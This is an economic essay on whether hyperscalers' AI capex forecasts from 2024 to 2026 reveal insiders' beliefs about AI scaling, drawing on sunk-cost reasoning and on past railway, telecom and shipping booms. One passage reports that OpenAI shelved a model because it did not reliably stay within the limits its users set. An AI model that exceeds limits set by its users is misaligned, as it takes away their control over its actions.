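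The result also depends on how the companies are sorted. Counting Ellison as a controlling founder would widen the gap, because Oracle roughly tripled its capex in 2025, though its quarters end on different dates. Counting Alphabet as a company under hired management, because Pichai runs it, would raise that group's growth to 83% and that of Meta and SpaceX to 108%.

### Finishing a half-built data center

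Companies may also keep spending because they have already spent so much. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer described a theater that sold season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price attended about four plays on average, and the others just over three. All of them held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should not have affected whether they went.

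The researchers also asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane when a rival launched a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% would spend the last of the research money on it, but only 17% would spend the same sum to start such a project. Letting money already spent influence a decision in this way is called the sunk-cost fallacy.

But finishing a project can be sensible even when starting it was a mistake. Suppose a data center costs 100 and a company has already spent 70, none of which it can recover. Finishing makes sense if the company expects the completed site to bring in more than the remaining 30, even if that is less than the full 100.

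In the base example, a site that costs 100 would bring in 200 if scaling continued and 40 if it stopped, for a gain of 100 or a loss of 60. The belief threshold falls as construction proceeds.

| Already spent | Cost to finish | Belief threshold for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 70 | 19% |
| 60 | 40 | 0% |
| 70 | 30 | 0% |

After spending 70, even a company certain that scaling is over should finish the site, because finishing reduces its total loss from 70 to 60. If the finished site would bring in only 20 without further scaling, the company should stop, and a manager who carried on because of the 70 already spent would be committing the sunk cost fallacy. An outsider would see a completed building whether the manager had finished it for a sound reason or because of the fallacy.

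Managers may also have personal reasons to finish projects. Jensen observed that canceling projects threatens the careers of the people who work on them, so companies often fail to cut back until a crisis forces them to.

The first commitment to a site therefore reveals more about managers' beliefs than the later spending needed to complete it. Much of a year's capex may result from decisions made a year or two earlier, when managers knew less about how models would progress. New sites and leases are better evidence of what they believe now.

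If the company could sell the unfinished site for 50, finishing it would in effect cost 80, and the threshold would go back up to 25%. Spending is also more informative than the example of a half-built shell suggests, because a company can often order chips late in construction. Filling a finished building with new processors is another large decision, although it takes less confidence to justify than it would if the building did not yet exist.

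Abandoning a site is much stronger evidence about insiders' beliefs than completing one. A company that has spent 70 on a data center and stops, though it can afford the remaining 30, must expect the finished data center to bring in less than 30.

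## What spending plans did after reports of a plateau

Companies rarely abandon half-built data centers, so outsiders mostly watch whether hyperscalers lower their spending forecasts when AI seems to disappoint. AI has seemed to disappoint several times since November 2024, and the forecasts nearly always held or rose. A defender of the popular argument could say that insiders knew better than the doubters.

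### What the November 2024 reports claimed

The Information published the first report by November 9, writing that the number of people using AI products was soaring while the underlying models were improving more slowly. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) reports that OpenAI employees who tested the company's next model, code-named Orion, found a smaller improvement than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion was not consistently better at programming and could cost more to run. OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training data.

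Reuters followed on November 11 with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Three unnamed sources described delays and disappointing results at major labs. But much of the article was about a remedy, letting models work longer on each answer, as OpenAI's o1 did. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, expected a move from "massive pre-training clusters toward inference clouds". Someone who believed the whole article might have expected hyperscalers to build as much as before, though perhaps in different places.

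In a November 13 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's targets, and three said Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost. Dario Amodei said in a podcast that week that scaling laws were only empirical regularities. He said he was "going to bet in favour of them continuing" but wasn't certain.

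The three reports claimed that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains than labs had hoped, not that AI had stopped improving. That claim held up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers that July. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

### Five pieces of news and the forecasts that followed

The table shows the next forecast from each large spender, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's figures up to the spring of 2025 cover its fiscal year ending in June 2025, and the other amounts cover calendar years.

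| News | Microsoft | Meta | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau reports, November 9–13, 2024 | 80 (January 3) | 60–65 (January 24) | 75 (February 4) | About 100 (February 6) |
| DeepSeek sell-off, January 27, 2025 | No change announced (January 29) | 60–65, unchanged (January 29) | 75 (February 4) | About 100 (February 6) |
| Reports of canceled Microsoft leases, February–March 2025 | More than 80, unchanged | 64–72 (April) | 75, unchanged (April) | About 100, unchanged (May) |
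| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Faster growth in fiscal 2026 than in 2025 (October) | 70–72, up from 66–72 (October) | 91–93, up from 85 (October) | About 125, up from about 118 (October) |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | 170, down from 175 (October) | 135–145, up from 130–145 (October) | 195–205, unchanged (October) | About 220, unchanged (October) |

In the top row, Amazon's forecast was 20% higher than its spending the previous year, Alphabet's and Microsoft's were more than 40% higher, and the middle of Meta's range was 59% higher. Analysts had expected only about $58 billion from Alphabet, according to Deccan Herald, and $50.25 billion from Meta, according to Fox Business' *Facebook owner investing up to $65 billion toward AI in 2025*. Investors may have been less surprised than these estimates suggest. TipRanks reports that the brokerage Stifel thought Meta's range matched the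 high end of what investors expected.

But the companies had revealed much of this before the plateau reports. Tech Brew (2024) reported on November 1 that Meta expected "significant" spending growth in 2025. Alphabet also expected an increase, though probably a smaller one in percentage terms than in 2024. The $75 billion it planned to spend was consistent with that, a 43% increase after one of more than 60% in 2024.

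Microsoft's and Amazon's figures contained even less new information. Half of the fiscal year was already over when Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) gave the $80 billion figure. Microsoft had spent $20 billion in the first quarter, CFO Dive reports, which is a rate of $80 billion a year. Amazon had spent $26.3 billion in its latest quarter, and NBC Connecticut quotes Andy Jassy as saying that this was a reasonable guide to the rate for 2025.

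On November 5, 2024, days before the first plateau report, GuruFocus' *Hyperscaler Giants Project $300B Capex in 2025, Driven by AI Growth* (2024) reported Morgan Stanley's forecast that the large cloud companies would have $300 billion in capital expenditure in 2025. The four companies' own forecasts totaled about $318 billion. If the plateau reports changed anyone's plans, the change was too small to see in these totals.

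### DeepSeek and the opposite worry

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and cost far less to use. Nvidia then lost $593 billion of market value in one day, the largest such loss for any US-listed company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day*. Investors worried that AI was improving so cheaply that labs would need less hardware. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) said R1 might make Meta's spending look "bloated, not visionary."

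Meta is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Mark Zuckerberg announced the $60–65 billion range three days before the sell-off, and Meta (2025) repeated it two days after. But five days is too short for a company to rethink its budget, and Zuckerberg told analysts it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for capex.

GeekWire reports that Jassy argued cheaper AI would lead customers to use more of it. He may well have been right, as usage has since grown very fast. But his argument makes the spending harder to interpret, because hyperscalers had a different reason to build in each of three cases: larger training runs worked, labs turned to inference instead, or AI became cheap. If guidance would have risen in all three, we can't infer from it which one insiders expected.

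### Microsoft's canceled leases

Only Microsoft pulled back in this period. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but would keep growing strongly in all regions, and that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. A month later, TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the US and Europe over six months. The analysts thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than it expected to need, largely because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI.

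Microsoft's capex fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. It then rose to $24.2 billion in the second quarter, bringing the fiscal-year total to about $88 billion, and to $34.9 billion in the third.

Bloomberg's sources dated Orion's poor results to late summer 2024, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud provider and largest investor, probably knew about them. Microsoft gave up the sites over the following months. The timing suggests that it may have lost faith in giant training runs, but not in cloud computing.

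But Satya Nadella's explanation, that he didn't want to build for a single lab, fits just as well. OpenAI was also arranging for Oracle and SoftBank to build for it through Stargate. And TD Cowen reported that Google and Meta took over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up, so two companies with their own frontier labs still wanted it.

### A disappointing GPT-5

Many users thought GPT-5 was a modest improvement when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and some complained so much about losing the older GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it within days. In October, all four companies raised their spending forecasts. TipRanks reports that Alphabet attributed its increase to demand for its AI and cloud services. Microsoft had expected its capex to grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, but now expected it to grow faster.

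GPT-5 was a poor test of belief in larger training runs because OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI estimated in September 2025. Google and Meta could also judge progress from their own unreleased models, so they may have learned little from the reaction of ChatGPT's users.

### Forecasts during 2026

Alphabet told investors in February that it might spend as much as $185 billion in 2026. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total for the year at more than $640 billion as of January, including his own estimate for Microsoft, and at $720–745 billion as of July. The July total would have been about $15 billion higher without Microsoft's accounting change.

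Some of the increase came from higher prices. In April, Microsoft's Amy Hood attributed $25 billion of the company's $190 billion forecast to more expensive memory, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. A company that pays more for the same chips hasn't become more optimistic, although it must still think they are worth the higher price.

In October, the total was $720–740 billion. Microsoft's cut, which it blamed on late deliveries, was not a sign of lost faith in AI. Martin, in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reports that the company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the third quarter and fell short of that. But Hood expected spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*

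The companies set these forecasts about a month after OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on safety grounds, as the Associated Press reported in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set.

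OpenAI was worried about what its models could do, not about how little they had improved, so this was not a plateau. A long pause could still have reduced demand for training compute. Hyperscalers may have expected the pause to be short, or had enough other customers waiting that it didn't matter to them.

### What investors blamed in October 2026

Shareholders were less calm than managers. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, the largest drop in the company's history, erasing close to $500 billion in market value. Meta's shares had dropped about 7% the day after its results, and Amazon's fell about 7% in after-hours trading after it reported. Microsoft's rose more than 4% after hours but ended the next day slightly down.

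*Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) connects the falls to slower growth in the advertising and retail businesses that pay for AI. Analysts criticized Alphabet in particular because its search revenue missed expectations by about $2 billion and its free cash flow was negative when they had expected it to break even or better. IBTimes Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* adds that Alphabet's earnings included an $8.2 billion loss unrelated to its data centers, mainly on its stake in SpaceX.

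Investors' fear that people would ask chatbots instead of searching was nearly the opposite of a fear of a plateau, since better chatbots would make that switch more likely. If investors had concluded that AI progress was ending, chip makers' shares should probably have fallen the most, but The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) reports that the main index of chip makers fell only 1.4% that day.

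Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent capacity to Microsoft, each fell about 5% after hours on news of late deliveries at Microsoft, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Amazon repeated its $220 billion forecast within hours of Alphabet's record fall. Either investors' doubts did not sway Amazon's managers, or it was too late in the year to change much.

### Why the steady forecasts are weak evidence

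Much of a year's capex follows from earlier decisions, so a hyperscaler that changed its mind in November 2024 could have canceled only part of its 2025 spending. This problem has grown with the budgets. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capex forecast for the year. Forecasts made a year after a piece of news are a better test because companies have had time to act, but other things have also changed by then. For example, reasoning models had already given companies a new reason to want compute by the time they set their 2026 budgets.

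Insiders also knew about the disappointing results before the public did. OpenAI finished Orion's initial training in September 2024, and Google's managers presumably knew how Gemini was doing when Alphabet told investors in October that it would spend more in 2025. Google probably knew by October that its next model had disappointed, so that forecast is better evidence of its beliefs than the one it made in February. But the company may have been counting on other ways to improve its models, or on cloud customers to use the data centers anyway.

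The companies' accounts don't show which it was. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that hyperscalers do not formally separate their AI revenue from their ordinary cloud revenue. Meta did give a partial breakdown of its planned spending in January 2025, saying that most of its capex that year would go to its core business.

There is also no comparison group. All the large spenders saw the same reports, so nobody knows what they would have spent without those reports. Analysts' forecasts are a poor substitute, because companies often exceed them by a wide margin. If hyperscalers would normally have beaten Morgan Stanley's forecast by 20%, then beating it by 6% might mean that the plateau reports made them more cautious.

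Suppose forecasts would hold or rise 97% of the time if insiders still believed in larger training runs, and 85% of the time if they had privately given up on them but had contracts to honor and customers to serve. An outsider who saw a 50% chance that insiders still believed should raise it to 53% after one forecast held or rose. Five independent forecasts that did so would raise it to 66%, but the five rows of the table are far from independent, because many of the same contracts and customers lay behind all of them.

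### What happened to AI capabilities

Progress did continue. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* report the following best scores over time.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
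| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and by 24.7 points in the 21 months after. Epoch AI dates the speedup to about April 2024, so AI was already improving faster, at least by this measure, when the plateau reports came out.

The index doesn't refute the reports, because it measures how well models perform, not which method improved them. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. At the time of the reports, CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argued that pre-training was only one part of developing a model. An outsider who had read it, or the second half of the Reuters article, could have predicted continued progress without inside information.

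Hyperscalers were right to keep building, at least in the sense that models improved and customers came. But a company that would have kept building regardless of what it knew would also be right whenever the technology worked. The spending also helped bring about the progress, since labs used the new compute to develop better models.

In February 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $100 billion that year, and it spent $132 billion. Alphabet expected $75 billion and spent $91 billion. If the companies had known what was coming, their forecasts should have been more accurate. They may have held back part of what they knew or had trouble getting equipment any faster, but the repeated increases look more like responses to orders as they arrived than the result of foresight.

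### What a real cut would look like

In July 2026, Hood said that if demand weakened, Microsoft would slow its purchases of servers, its largest cost, and could also delay construction, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*. Short-lived assets such as chips made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter. At that share, halving those purchases for a year would reduce a $170 billion budget by about $64 billion, almost 13 times the cut Microsoft made in October.

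If insiders lost faith only in larger training runs, the change would be harder to detect, because companies might cancel only single-site clusters and fast links while total capex kept rising. Outsiders would learn more from new leases and purchase commitments, which should shrink before capex does, and from whether anyone else takes over the sites that a company gives up.

Meta has cut its spending plans before. In late 2022, it expected to spend $34–37 billion in 2023. It lowered that to $30–33 billion in February 2023, canceled several data center projects and wrote off more than $1 billion of data center assets. It ended up spending about $28 billion. Hyperscalers can therefore cut when they want to, which makes their steady forecasts since 2024 somewhat better evidence of what they believe. But a cut doesn't necessarily mean a company has lost faith in AI. Meta said it was switching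 to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and ordinary computing, and by 2025 it was spending $72 billion a year.

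## Whether infrastructure spending predicted outcomes in past booms

AI models kept improving after the plateau reports, but two years is too short to tell whether the data centers will repay their cost. Earlier infrastructure booms are over, so outsiders can compare what insiders spent with what they got. The questions for each boom are whether insiders believed in it, whether the technology worked, whether demand arrived when they expected, and whether investors profited.

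### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and Parliament authorized another 9,400 over the next four years. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Odlyzko estimates that the whole Railway Mania cost as much, relative to the size of the economy, as $4–5 trillion would in the United States today. Almost all of the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

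Odlyzko infers investors' implicit expectations from the public debates of the time. Enthusiasts talked of a network of at least 20,000 miles, which would have cost about £400 million, and of dividends of 10%. Those dividends would have required £40 million of profit a year. If running costs took 40% of revenue, as investors assumed, the railways needed annual revenue of about £67 million, though Odlyzko's own figure is £60 million. Their actual revenue was £6.1 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852.

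The companies built less than investors had imagined, and the lines they built earned little. By 1852 they had invested £269 million. Running costs took about half of revenue, which left roughly £7.5 million, a return of 2.8%.

Several moderate errors combined to produce this result. Suppose a company made a typical official forecast, that a railway line costing 100 would earn 7% a year. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the line needed revenue of 11.7 a year. On average, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue. The line would therefore have cost 150 and brought in about 7.6 a year, leaving 3.8 after running costs, a return of 2.5%. An index of railway share prices fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

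Railways succeeded as a technology. By 1905, their revenue had reached £109 million a year, or 6% of a GDP much larger than during the boom, and the network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles. Enthusiasts had predicted roughly the right size for the network, but it took more than half a century longer than they expected to reach it.

Many insiders were sincere. William Chaplin owned the largest stagecoach business in Britain, with about 2,000 employees, until he decided that railways would destroy it and sold out. He became chairman of the London and South Western Railway and its largest shareholder. Most of his fortune seems to have been in the company. He bought most of his shares at the height of the railway mania and never sold any. Other shareholders pushed him to expand faster than he wanted. One of them criticized the directors in 1846 for being too cautious, and later accused them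 of ruining the company by building too much.

But people who sincerely believed in railways could still deceive others about the costs. Promoters routinely left predictable expenses out of the estimates they gave Parliament, and Odlyzko writes that every knowledgeable insider knew it.

### The lesson investors took from an earlier success

The mania of the 1840s followed a smaller one in the 1830s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the earlier mania as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The table compares forecasts and results, in thousands of pounds, for six of the railways from the 1830s. The historian M. C. Reed compiled the figures.

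| | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 5,687 | 11,597 |
| Revenue | 1,046 | 841 |
| Profit before interest | 585 | 520 |
| Return on cost | 10.3% | 4.5% |

These railways earned a fifth less revenue than forecast, yet by the 1840s nearly everyone believed that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was partly true, because more passengers came than forecast, but they made shorter trips and to some extent paid less per mile. Investors concluded that official forecasts were safe minimums, and so expected 10% from lines forecast to return only 7%.

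Observers of AI could make the same mistake by counting tokens instead of money. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the number of tokens grew more than twice as fast as large customers' spending.

Railway managers and readers of the railway newspapers had figures that would have corrected the belief that revenue had far exceeded forecasts. Construction had cost twice as much as planned and dividends averaged about 5% instead of the promised 10–15%, so revenue could not have been far above forecast. Revenue per mile then fell 27% between 1845 and 1848. Investors kept paying for construction anyway, partly because finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it.

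### Telecommunications, 1996 to 2001

American telecommunications companies invested roughly $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to competition. Long-distance fiber networks alone cost on the order of $100 billion.

The usual justification was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in an April 1998 paper and attributed it to UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. In a follow-up message, he adds that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network rather than total internet traffic.

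Traffic did double about every 100 days for a short time in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 on, it roughly doubled each year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, which draws on his research with Kerry Coffman at AT&T. Over four years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold.

Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994, the main US internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for the next six years would have increased that almost 17-million-fold. Odlyzko calculated that, even with a generous estimate of 500 million internet users worldwide, each would then have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online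 for less than an hour a day.

Executives used claims of rapid traffic growth to argue that there could not be too much fiber. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited traffic doubling every three or four months as proof that demand would soon exceed the supply of fiber in the United States. In 2002, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that less than 3% of installed fiber was in use. That figure somewhat exaggerates the waste, because adding spare strands costs little compared with digging the trench. But new equipment also let each strand carry far more data, so capacity grew even where companies laid no new fiber.

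Equipment makers lent their customers money to keep buying, as Nvidia supports some of its customers today. Lucent had promised about $8 billion of such financing by 2000, including up to $2 billion for Winstar, a young wireless company. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, followed in January 2002, and WorldCom filed that July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value.

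WorldCom also shows that capex figures can be false. Its managers fraudulently inflated profits by recording as capital expenditure billions of dollars in fees for using other companies' networks. This overstated the company's investment, so its reported capex was a flawed measure of its faith in the internet.

Demand eventually arrived as traffic kept growing, and video services later ran over fiber laid during the boom. But many of the people who had paid for the networks no longer owned them. In 2003, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what its network had cost to build.

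### Why people with the data were wrong together

Network operators could see their own traffic, so they should have known that the 100-day claim was false, and many of their engineers did. According to Odlyzko's *off-topic* summary of what engineers told him in 2010, those who had worked at large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the end of the decade that the claim was wrong. They could see the traffic that other networks exchanged with theirs, and they heard from suppliers how much equipment competitors were buying. Newcomers at small companies tended to believe the claim because their own traffic was growing very fast. One recalled 1,000-fold growth in two years.

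The experienced engineers had reasons to keep quiet. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in a small profession. At Genuity, one of the large networks, managers worried that if they said the internet was growing more slowly than people thought, customers would suspect that Genuity was losing market share. The claim that the internet was growing explosively was also useful inside companies, since nobody who believed it examined an expansion plan closely.

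Knowledge of the internet's actual growth rate did not spread well even within AT&T. The company's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold each year, while researchers elsewhere in the company had publicly estimated that it only doubled. When Odlyzko met the unit's managers in late 2000, AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year. If the whole internet had been growing tenfold, AT&T would have been losing more than half its market share every year. Since internet traffic was only doubling, AT&T's share was doubling each year. Odlyzko expected the managers to be pleased, but many were disappointed, partly because saying they were falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

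Physical shortages made the claim harder to disprove. Traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because suppliers couldn't deliver enough equipment and connections. Operators then added capacity very fast in 1997 and 1998, which seemed to confirm that demand was exploding. But extra capacity did not create much traffic by itself. On the link between Switzerland's university network and the United States, capacity grew 165% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while traffic grew 88%. At those rates, capacity multiplied about 100-fold and traffic 20-fold, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four-fifths. Users got a faster connection, but a company that had to charge for traffic would have been in trouble.

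The popular argument about AI spending assumes that an insider's budget reflects what the company knows. The telecommunications boom weakens that assumption, because the people with the best information often did not set the budgets, and those who did had reasons not to ask. The same could happen in AI if a lab's researchers saw progress slow while the cloud company building infrastructure for the lab relied on the lab's sales forecasts.

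### Two cases that went differently

European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks in 2000, when investors expected phones to become the main way people used the internet. The British auction raised £22.5 billion. The German one raised €50.8 billion from six companies, which paid about €8.4 billion each. Two of the six soon gave up their plans, as Quam stopped operating in 2002 and MobilCom gave its licence back in 2003. The technology worked, but large numbers of people began using mobile data only after smartphones spread, from about 2007.

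The bids are poor evidence of how valuable the companies thought 3G would be, because an established operator without a licence also risked losing its existing customers. If it expected to gain 4 billion euros of new profit from 3G and to lose 5 billion of existing profit without it, it would bid up to 9 billion. The licence fees also went to governments instead of paying for construction, whereas failed railway companies at least left railways behind.

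Amazon's cloud business, by contrast, succeeded despite early doubts from investors. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and that November *BusinessWeek* put Jeff Bezos on its cover with the headline "Amazon's Risky Bet". Many investors wanted him to concentrate on the online store. In April 2015, Amazon first published separate results for the cloud business, AWS, which was earning $265 million a quarter on revenue of $1.57 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, its quarterly operating income was $17.8 billion.

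Bezos and his colleagues understood the business better than outsiders did, so their spending was a useful signal that most outsiders ignored. But the spending was small. Amazon's total capital expenditure in 2006 was $216 million, about 2% of sales. The company could learn from early customers before spending more, and it would have survived if the service had attracted none. Few large companies were making the same bet, so Amazon was not copying or racing rivals. Today's AI spending differs in each of these respects.

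### What shipping shows over many cycles

A study of one industry over several decades is a useful check on individual stories, which can support almost any conclusion. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson used data from 1976 on to examine ships that carry dry bulk cargo, such as coal, iron ore and grain. These ships are similar and trade in an active second-hand market, so the researchers could estimate what an owner earned by buying a ship, renting it out and selling it later.

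When rental rates were high, ship prices rose and owners ordered many new ships. Those who bought ships at such times earned low returns, while those who bought when rates were low and owners were scrapping ships did well. Expected annual returns varied by tens of percentage points between booms and busts.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes. Owners expect high demand to last longer than it usually does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. The second mistake can cause losses even when demand holds up, as an example with invented numbers shows.

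Suppose the daily rate for a ship, in thousands of dollars, is 200 minus the number of ships, and an owner needs 50 to earn a normal return. With 150 ships, the rate is 50. Demand then rises permanently, so the rate becomes 230 minus the number of ships, or 80 with the current fleet. If owners foresaw one another's orders, they would add 30 ships, and the rate would return to 50. But if each expects to earn close to 80 and together they order 40, the rate falls to 40 when the ships arrive, below the 50 they need, even though every owner was right about demand.

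A real collapse can be much worse, because orders can't be undone quickly. The Baltic Dry Index, which tracks freight rates, fell 94% between May and December 2008, and shipyards kept delivering ships that owners had ordered during the boom.

Heavy spending in shipping predicted low returns, much as it did for the listed companies that Titman and colleagues studied. It was still a fairly good sign of what owners believed, because they were spending their own and their lenders' money on ships they expected to be profitable.

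### Scoring the cases

| Case | Did insiders believe? | Did the technology work? | Did demand arrive on time? | Did investors profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes, after a slump |
| British railways, 1840s | Mostly | Yes | No, decades late | Mostly not |
| US telecommunications, 1996–2001 | Many executives did, many engineers didn't | Yes | No, years late | Mostly not |
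| European 3G licences, 2000 | Probably | Yes | No, years late | Mostly not on the licences |
| Amazon's early cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dry bulk shipping booms | Yes | Already proven | Often faded | Low returns on average |

Insiders were largely sincere and the technology worked in the failures as well as the successes, so neither factor can explain why investors' results differed. Those results depended mainly on when paying customers arrived, what the assets had cost and how much competitors had built. Someone who correctly infers from AI infrastructure spending that executives are sincere has therefore learned little about whether shareholders will do well.

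Past booms give some support to the idea that large private investment follows technologies that matter. Someone who bet in 1847 that railways would transform Britain, or in 2000 that the internet would transform commerce, would have been right. But most critics of these booms doubted the profits rather than the technology, so the spending was evidence for a claim that few people disputed.

### How AI compares

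| | Railways, 1840s | US telecommunications | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak annual spending, share of GDP | 7.3% | About 1.5% | 2.4% (2026 forecast) |
| Life of the assets | Decades | 20 years or more for fiber | About six years for servers, decades for buildings |
| Main source of money | Individual shareholders | Debt, new shares, vendor loans | Companies' own cash, with growing debt |
| Use of capacity | Revenue per mile falling from 1846 | Under 3% of fiber in use in 2002 | Customers waiting for more |

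Spending as a share of GDP is a weak guide to how a boom ends. Wachter and Wachter put AI spending at 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, a little below the telecommunications peak, and estimate 3.4% for 2027. The 2.4% forecast for 2026 is closest to the railway boom of the 1830s, which peaked at about 2% of British GDP and was profitable for investors. The telecommunications boom peaked at a smaller share of GDP and ended far worse.

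Because chips have short lives, an AI glut could clear much sooner than one in shipping or fiber. If AI companies overbuilt and then stopped buying, a stock of equipment that lost a quarter of its capacity each year would shrink by 58% in three years, while a fleet of ships that lost 4% a year would shrink by only 12%. But companies that bought failed railways and fiber networks cheaply could use them for decades, and anyone who buys a bankrupt company's chips will soon have to replace them.

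AI has a clearer advantage in its source of funds. Most hyperscalers could survive writing off a bad year of capex, while Global Crossing had no other business to cover its losses. The advantage is smaller for neoclouds and labs, and it has been shrinking for the largest companies as they borrow more.

AI companies also appear to be using more of their capacity than the telecommunications companies did. The shortage of chips is good evidence that they have not yet repeated the fiber glut. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because ships were also fully booked, at very high rates, when owners ordered too many. The risk of a glut depends on the supply that companies have ordered but not yet received, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have all ordered a great deal. However, demand for computing has been growing far faster than the world's trade in coal and grain ever did,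 so it could absorb much larger additions to supply.

### Which booms people remember

All these comparisons suffer from a selection problem, because people tend to remember booms that ended in disaster. Suppose ten large investment booms succeeded and ten failed, and historians write about eight of the failures but only two of the successes. A reader would conclude that 80% of booms fail, when the true figure is 50%. The railway boom of the 1830s, for example, succeeded, but Odlyzko notes that the literature seldom mentions it, even though it was about half the size of the later railway boom.

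The example of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the opposite problem, because people tell the story only because it succeeded and rarely recall the many unpopular projects that lost shareholders' money and then disappeared. In 2006, an outsider could not have known whether AWS would succeed or lose money, as Meta's Reality Labs later did.

A fairer test would choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they ended. The shipping study does this by including every year, good and bad, but it covers only one industry. Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You (2019) did the same for share prices, identifying 40 episodes since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites the study's finding that sharp rises make a crash more likely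 but do not necessarily lower average returns.

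## What insiders do with their own money, careers and shares

William Chaplin, the coach owner who became a railway chairman, put most of his fortune into his own railway and never sold. His shares are better evidence of what he believed than the railway's construction budget, because he would lose his own money if the railway failed. People in AI also make choices that can cost them money, such as keeping shares they could sell or resigning before they receive stock. These choices are evidence of what they believe only if a doubter in the same position would probably have chosen differently.

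### Keeping a large stake

Hayne Leland and David Pyle, in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977), modeled an owner who knows more than investors about a project and wants to sell part of it. Having most of her wealth in one project is risky, so she would normally rather sell and spread her money. If she keeps a large share anyway, investors can conclude that she expects the project to do well. In a simplified version of the model, they infer:

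value above cost = c × [−ln(1 − a) − a]

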